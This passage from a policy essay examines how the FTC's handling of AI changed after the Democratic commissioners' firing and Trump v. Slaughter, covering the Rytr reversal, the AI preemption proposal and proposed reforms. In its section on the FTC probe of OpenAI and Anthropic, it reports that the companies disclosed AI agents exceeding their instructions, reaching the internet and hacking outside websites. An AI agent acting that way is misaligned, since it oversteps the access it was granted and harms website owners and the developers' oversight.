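The two positions can be reconciled, because Rytr had made no misleading claim, whereas the proposal concerns what developers lead their own customers to believe. But the FTC relies partly on promises that companies allegedly implied, which gives it wide discretion over whom to accuse.

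This is also clearer evidence of presidential direction than the Rytr reversal. The AI Action Plan asked the FTC to review old orders and let it decide which to change. Executive Order 14365 assumed that the FTC Act preempts some state laws and told the agency to explain when it does. Ferguson said public comments would help the FTC write a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

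### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In the months before, AI companies had disclosed cases in which their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites.

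Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) recounted a CBS News report that the FTC had opened the investigation that summer and an ABC News report that it concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts. The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Section 5 generally does not cover true nonprofits, so METR may be more useful to the FTC as a source of evidence than as a target. In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) expected formal demands for information within weeks. The subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that Curi reported show that the inquiry has gone beyond voluntary questions.

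In 2024 Ferguson said that ignorance about AI was a reason for the FTC "to stay our hand". Two years later he was leading an investigation of two of the most important developers. Differences between the cases may explain much of the change. He had faulted the Rytr case because nobody could point to a harmful use, while the developers had themselves disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

The investigation became public a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC may have been following the evidence regardless of that agreement, or the administration may have wanted to keep pressure on the companies. The timing alone does not favor either explanation.

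The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining. If it is examining the hacking, Ferguson's main defense of Rytr would give the developers limited help. Rytr could say that any fraud would have been a customer's choice, but no customer has misused an agent that exceeds its instructions during a company's own tests. If the FTC charged unfairness, however, it would still have to show injury to consumers, and the owner of a hacked website may not be one of the developer's customers.

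## What Democrats argue and how well the record supports it

In their main statements about the firings, elected Democrats said little about AI. They argued that a president who can fire FTC commissioners can make the agency protect friendly companies and punish unfriendly ones in any industry. Legal commentators have since applied the argument to AI. The FTC's record supports parts of the argument but does not show that removal protection would have changed many of the agency's AI decisions.

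### What Democrats said

Democrats had some warning. On February 12, 2025, the Justice Department told Senator Richard Durbin that it would no longer defend removal protections for commissions like the FTC, according to PPI's *A Defense of the For-Cause Termination Provisions of the FTC Act*. Eight days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Ferguson whether he had talked to the White House about removing Slaughter or Bedoya, and what he had said about commissioners' right to dissent from the president's positions (Blumenthal 2025).

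On March 18, the day of the firings, Slaughter said the administration feared what opposition commissioners would say if Trump told Ferguson to treat powerful corporations "with kid gloves". Bedoya said Trump wanted the FTC to be "a lapdog for his golfing buddies", according to Axios' *Trump fires Democratic FTC commissioners* (2025). Roll Call's *Trump fires Democratic FTC commissioners Slaughter, Bedoya* quoted Slaughter conceding that removing opposition voices "may not change what the Trump majority can do", though she said it would change whether anyone held the majority to account.

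The next day, 28 senators led by Amy Klobuchar, Durbin and Maria Cantwell asked Trump to reverse the firings. In a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2025), they argued that presidents already had enough influence through nominations, the choice of chair and the budget. They did not mention AI.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky led a second letter on March 26, warning that Trump could use the FTC for "partisan retribution or favor". The text published by Senator Warren's office (2025) mentions AI once, in reference to guidance for businesses. The day before the firings, the FTC had taken down four years of blog posts, including advice on how to avoid creating chatbots that break the law. In an April letter, Garcia and Nadler (2025) cited a news report on the deletions in a footnote.

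The deletions are an awkward example for Democrats, because Slaughter and Bedoya were still in office when the posts disappeared. Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* points out that the chair, whom the president picks, already controlled much of the agency's daily work. Removal protection gave minority commissioners votes and a public voice but no control over the website.

On April 14, 251 Democratic members of Congress filed a court brief supporting the commissioners. They relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the long history of independent commissions and Congress's constitutional power to limit removals. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democrats Fight Back Against Trump's Attacks on the FTC and Independent Agencies* (2025), the leaders' accompanying statements were about prices, scams and monopolies.

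Democrats questioned Ferguson at a Senate hearing on April 15, 2026. Andy Kim asked whether anyone in the administration had told him to take up or drop particular cases. Ferguson said no, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), but added that he follows the president's "lawful orders". Ed Markey asked whether he had discussed specific investigations with the White House. Ferguson replied that he had discussed "policy questions" with its advisers, but would not describe his conversations with Trump. His answers neither show interference nor rule it out, since an order to give some kinds of cases low priority could well be lawful.

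Senators raised AI at the hearing separately from the firings. Kim asked what powers the FTC lacked to protect children from chatbots, and John Hickenlooper asked about scams that use cloned voices. No senator mentions the Rytr reversal in the transcript, though part of Markey's questioning is missing from it.

Democrats still wanted Ferguson's FTC to police AI. In October 2025, Senators Schiff and Padilla urged the agency to make sure its chatbot review covered the full range of dangers to children (*Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*).

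### How commentators connected the ruling to AI

The explicit argument about AI appeared in Lawfare, a legal publication, after the Supreme Court ruled. In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026) notes that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the FTC has to decide for itself when a claim about an AI system becomes deceptive or a risky design becomes unfair. Its commissioners now make those decisions knowing that the president can fire them. Branch expects this to gradually affect the agency's priorities and its reading of the law.

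Branch's main evidence is the proposed policy on AI accuracy, in which the FTC suggested that Section 5 could preempt some state AI laws. The agency had usually treated federal consumer law as a minimum that states could exceed. Its Business Opportunity Rule, for example, leaves in place state laws that offer equal or greater protection.

The Court's ruling is unlikely to have caused the proposal, which came out two days later and which Trump had ordered the previous December. But the commissioners had worked under the threat of dismissal since March 2025. Ferguson may not have needed that threat to follow the president's order. He told the 2026 hearing that even Joe Biden, who first appointed him, had the right to fire him. Removal protection lets a commissioner refuse the president, but it makes little difference to one who believes the president should set the agenda.

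In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) worried more about the treatment of individual developers. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its newest models and did not publish the standards the department had applied. Presidents already controlled both departments, so these events show how a government can single out an AI company but are not evidence that the FTC has done so.

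The ruling also makes it harder to create a new AI regulator. In 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an "independent oversight body" to license AI systems, Wilf-Townsend noted. Ben Rossen, a former FTC staff member who now works at OpenAI, wrote that an independent federal body with power over the most capable models had become much harder to create, "if not impossible", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*.

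### Protection against political favors

In her *Keynote Remarks* (2026), delivered on August 3, Slaughter gave the fullest Democratic account of what removal protection achieved. She said it guarded against corruption, made the majority engage with opposing views, rewarded agreements that would last, and let commissioners dissent in public. She did not mention AI, but each claim can be checked against the FTC's AI cases.

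Slaughter used "corruption" to mean decisions made out of fear of being fired for refusing to help the president's friends. She argued that protection from firing mattered for commissioners from the president's own party as well as the opposition. Her example was Joe Simons, the Republican who chaired the FTC in Trump's first term. According to press reports, Trump pressed him to use the agency against political speech, and Simons refused. Slaughter thinks Simons could refuse because Trump was facing reelection and was not yet willing to ignore the law and fire him. If she is right, Simons's job depended partly on Trump's restraint.

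She also compared two settlements. In 2019 the Republican majority settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion. Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, the other Democrat, dissented because they thought the terms were too weak to deter the company, but she did not suspect a political deal. In 2025, after the firings, the FTC settled with Amazon for $2.5 billion just before a trial over claims that it had trapped people who wanted to cancel Prime subscriptions. She said Amazon had by then given $2 million to Trump's inauguration, contributed to his White House ballroom and paid Melania Trump $40 million for the rights to a documentary.

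Slaughter said she did not know whether Amazon got a special deal, because she could not see the confidential evidence. Ferguson told the Senate that the settlement included the largest civil penalty the FTC had ever won for breaking one of its rules. Her comparison is good evidence that the firings made the agency harder to trust, but not that Amazon bought leniency.

The AI record contains no clear example of leniency toward a donor either. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises the opposite concern, that the FTC might pursue companies that have fallen out of favor. The developers' own disclosures gave the agency a legitimate reason to investigate. But a Democratic commissioner could have examined the evidence and told the public whether the investigation looked fair, and the FTC now has no commissioner from outside the president's party to do that.

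### Opposing views and lasting agreements

Slaughter argued that a majority can fix a weak case before it reaches a judge if it hears objections early. A majority that wants its decisions to survive the next election also has a reason to seek votes from the other party. In 2021, as acting chair of a commission split 2–2, she sought Republican support for challenging the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes a cancer test. When the case came back to the commission for a final opinion, Khan worked to win over Christine Wilson, by then the only Republican. Wilson agreed that the merger was illegal but disputed part of the analysis, and an appeals court adopted much of her reasoning.

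Late in Biden's term, the Democrats also made concessions to win Republican votes for a new merger reporting form. In *What Humphrey's Legacy Protects*, Slaughter (2026) wrote that the Republicans had since kept the form and defended it in court. By August, litigation had put the form's future in doubt, but she was confident that Republicans would have scrapped it at once if it had passed on a party-line vote.

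Operation AI Comply seems to fit this pattern. The four cases with unanimous votes survived the change of administration, while the Rytr case, which passed 3–2, did not. But five cases are a small sample, and they differed in more than their votes. FTC staff called the three business opportunity schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies", as Reed Smith noted, and the DoNotPay case was about unsupported advertising. The Rytr case depended on a disputed theory about when a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do. The strength of the other four cases probably explains both why Republicans voted for them and why they later left them in place.

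The Democrats might have won a Republican vote in the Rytr case by arguing that the company had reason to suspect fraud, or by limiting bulk generation instead of banning the review tool. Commissioners' protection from removal allowed the Republican minority to object but didn't require the majority to compromise.

Removal protection also did not guarantee that the commission had minority members. Wilson and another Republican, Noah Phillips, left by choice, so Khan's FTC brought the Rite Aid case with only Democrats on the commission. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former FTC technologist, told Axios that the agency's bipartisanship had rested on "leadership restraint" and had eroded under Biden. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair, similarly attributed the benefits Slaughter described more to the agency's customs than to removal protection, according to the American Antitrust Institute's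 *Rapporteur's Report* (2026). On AI, Chilson is only partly right, because commissioners from both parties supported most of Operation AI Comply and voted to publish the report on AI partnerships.

### The value of a public dissent

Slaughter's case for public dissent has the most support in the AI record. Ferguson made a similar case in March 2025, shortly before the firings, when he said it was "helpful for markets, for courts, for litigants, for government transparency" when members of the other party called out an agency that was exceeding the law. He added that he had written more than 400 pages of dissents.

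The Rytr dissents by Ferguson and Holyoak were two of the most influential dissents, and they laid the groundwork for the reversal, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. When Ferguson and Meador set the order aside, no Democrat remained on the commission to dissent. A dissenter could have pointed to Rytr's usage records and checked the confidential file for more evidence. Public comments provided some of this scrutiny for the proposed policy on AI accuracy, but outsiders cannot provide it for an investigation whose evidence they cannot see.

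At the 2026 hearing, Klobuchar asked Ferguson whether he still thought the commission worked best with members of both parties. He answered that dissent helps when a majority is "departing from the law and running amuck", and that the commission under Trump "has not had that problem". By that standard, the majority itself decides whether dissent is needed. Members of a one-party commission can still disagree in public, but Slaughter believed that Ferguson and Meador had not done so until late July 2026.

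### Would protection have saved the Rytr order?

Removal protection might have delayed the Rytr reversal, but probably not for long. If Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed, Republicans would have had a 3–2 majority from April 2025, when the Senate confirmed Meador, until Holyoak left to become a federal prosecutor. They could have set the order aside during that time. By the actual vote in December, the commission would have been split 2–2, and the motion would have failed if both Democrats had still supported the order. Republicans could then have waited for the Senate to confirm another Republican.

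One of Slaughter's goals for reform is that control of the FTC should change with the presidency. At-will removal could make that harder. If Trump appoints no Democrats, a Democratic president taking office in 2029 would have no Democratic commissioner to name as chair. Slaughter warned that the new president might have to choose between a Republican chair and an agency with no commissioners.

Protection from removal could have mattered more for the proposed policy on AI accuracy, because Trump's executive order dictated more of the result. On a full commission with three Republicans, one who doubted the preemption theory could have joined the Democrats and blocked the policy. Ferguson and Meador may believe in the theory, but their votes are weaker evidence of that because the president can fire them for voting no.

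### The case for presidential control

Ferguson says the president's power to remove commissioners is "necessary to ensure democratic accountability". Voters choose a president, who then sets priorities for the executive branch. Ben Ray Luján asked Ferguson and Meador whether they would go quietly if a Democratic president fired them in 2029, and both said yes.

The argument has some force for AI. Congress has not decided how to balance innovation against the risks, and voters cannot remove a commissioner who gets the balance wrong. But voters judge a president on many issues at once and are unlikely to punish one for an investigation that the FTC quietly dropped, especially if no commissioner tells them about it.

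Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned about the cost of an FTC that goes too far. Khan's FTC had worked on a rule about AI and algorithmic pricing but never published it. Ferguson said a preliminary analysis by the agency's economists had found "staggering" costs, and Cruz cited reports of more than $65 billion over ten years. The analysis is confidential, so the public cannot check the estimate or compare it with the expected benefits.

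White House review might catch such problems. Susan Dudley, who once led the office that reviews federal regulations, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* that weighing costs and benefits makes rules better. Presidents had long exempted independent commissions from this review, but Trump ended the exemption in 2025. Dudley thinks the Court's ruling affirms his power to do so, though she worries that policy will swing more widely between administrations. Her argument is strongest for broad rules like the one on pricing. The FTC has handled AI mostly through individual cases, and the benefits of analyzing rules better don't justify letting the White House choose whom the agency sues.

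Some defenders of independence come from outside the Democratic Party. William Kovacic, whom George W. Bush made FTC chair in 2008, joined a bipartisan group of former chairs in asking the Supreme Court to keep removal protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Foreseeability of Disruptive Policy Events*, Kovacic (2026) argued that presidents already had significant ways to influence the agency and called the idea that its commissioners were unaccountable a "fiction". Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, took the other side at the August conference where Slaughter spoke. He said many executive agencies work well even though the president can fire their leaders.

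### What could replace removal protection

Congress could require a quorum, perhaps one that includes members of both parties, before the FTC acts. Andrew Gavil, a law professor at Howard University, warned at the conference that a president could defeat such a rule by refusing to nominate anyone, or the Senate could do so by refusing to confirm nominees. To discourage this, Slaughter suggested that no merger be allowed to go ahead without a quorum, which would put pressure on companies and politicians to get the seats filled. A similar default would not work as well for AI cases, because a company under investigation would benefit if the FTC could not act.

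A supermajority rule requiring four votes would give the minority more power, because no party may hold more than three seats and the majority would need a vote from outside its party. The rule would have protected the Rytr order from a party-line reversal, but it would also have stopped Khan from adopting the order. A president could still fire the minority commissioners and leave the commission unable to act.

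Slaughter also wants Congress to guarantee every commissioner equal access to staff. When she briefly returned in September 2025, she learned that staff could no longer communicate directly with any commissioner except the chair. Equal access would help a dissenting commissioner understand a technical AI case, but it would do little if the president appoints no dissenters.

Former officials also discussed letting courts review FTC settlements, as they already do for the Justice Department's antitrust settlements. Gavil warned that extending that review to decisions not to sue might encourage agencies to avoid enforcement altogether. States can bring their own consumer protection cases, but many have less money than the FTC, and the FTC's preemption theory could weaken the AI laws they rely on.

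Wilf-Townsend proposed giving part of the job to independent auditors, who would test AI developers' safety claims under federal oversight. A president could not fire the auditors by letter, and they could hire experts more easily than the government can. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require companies that develop the most advanced AI to undergo annual outside audits of their safety practices.

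Auditors have their own reasons to go easy on a company, especially if it chooses and pays them. Wilf-Townsend cited a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors under that arrangement systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. AI audits could use the same safeguards. But someone with legal power would still have to act on any serious problem an auditor found, and at the federal level that would probably be an agency whose leaders the president can fire.
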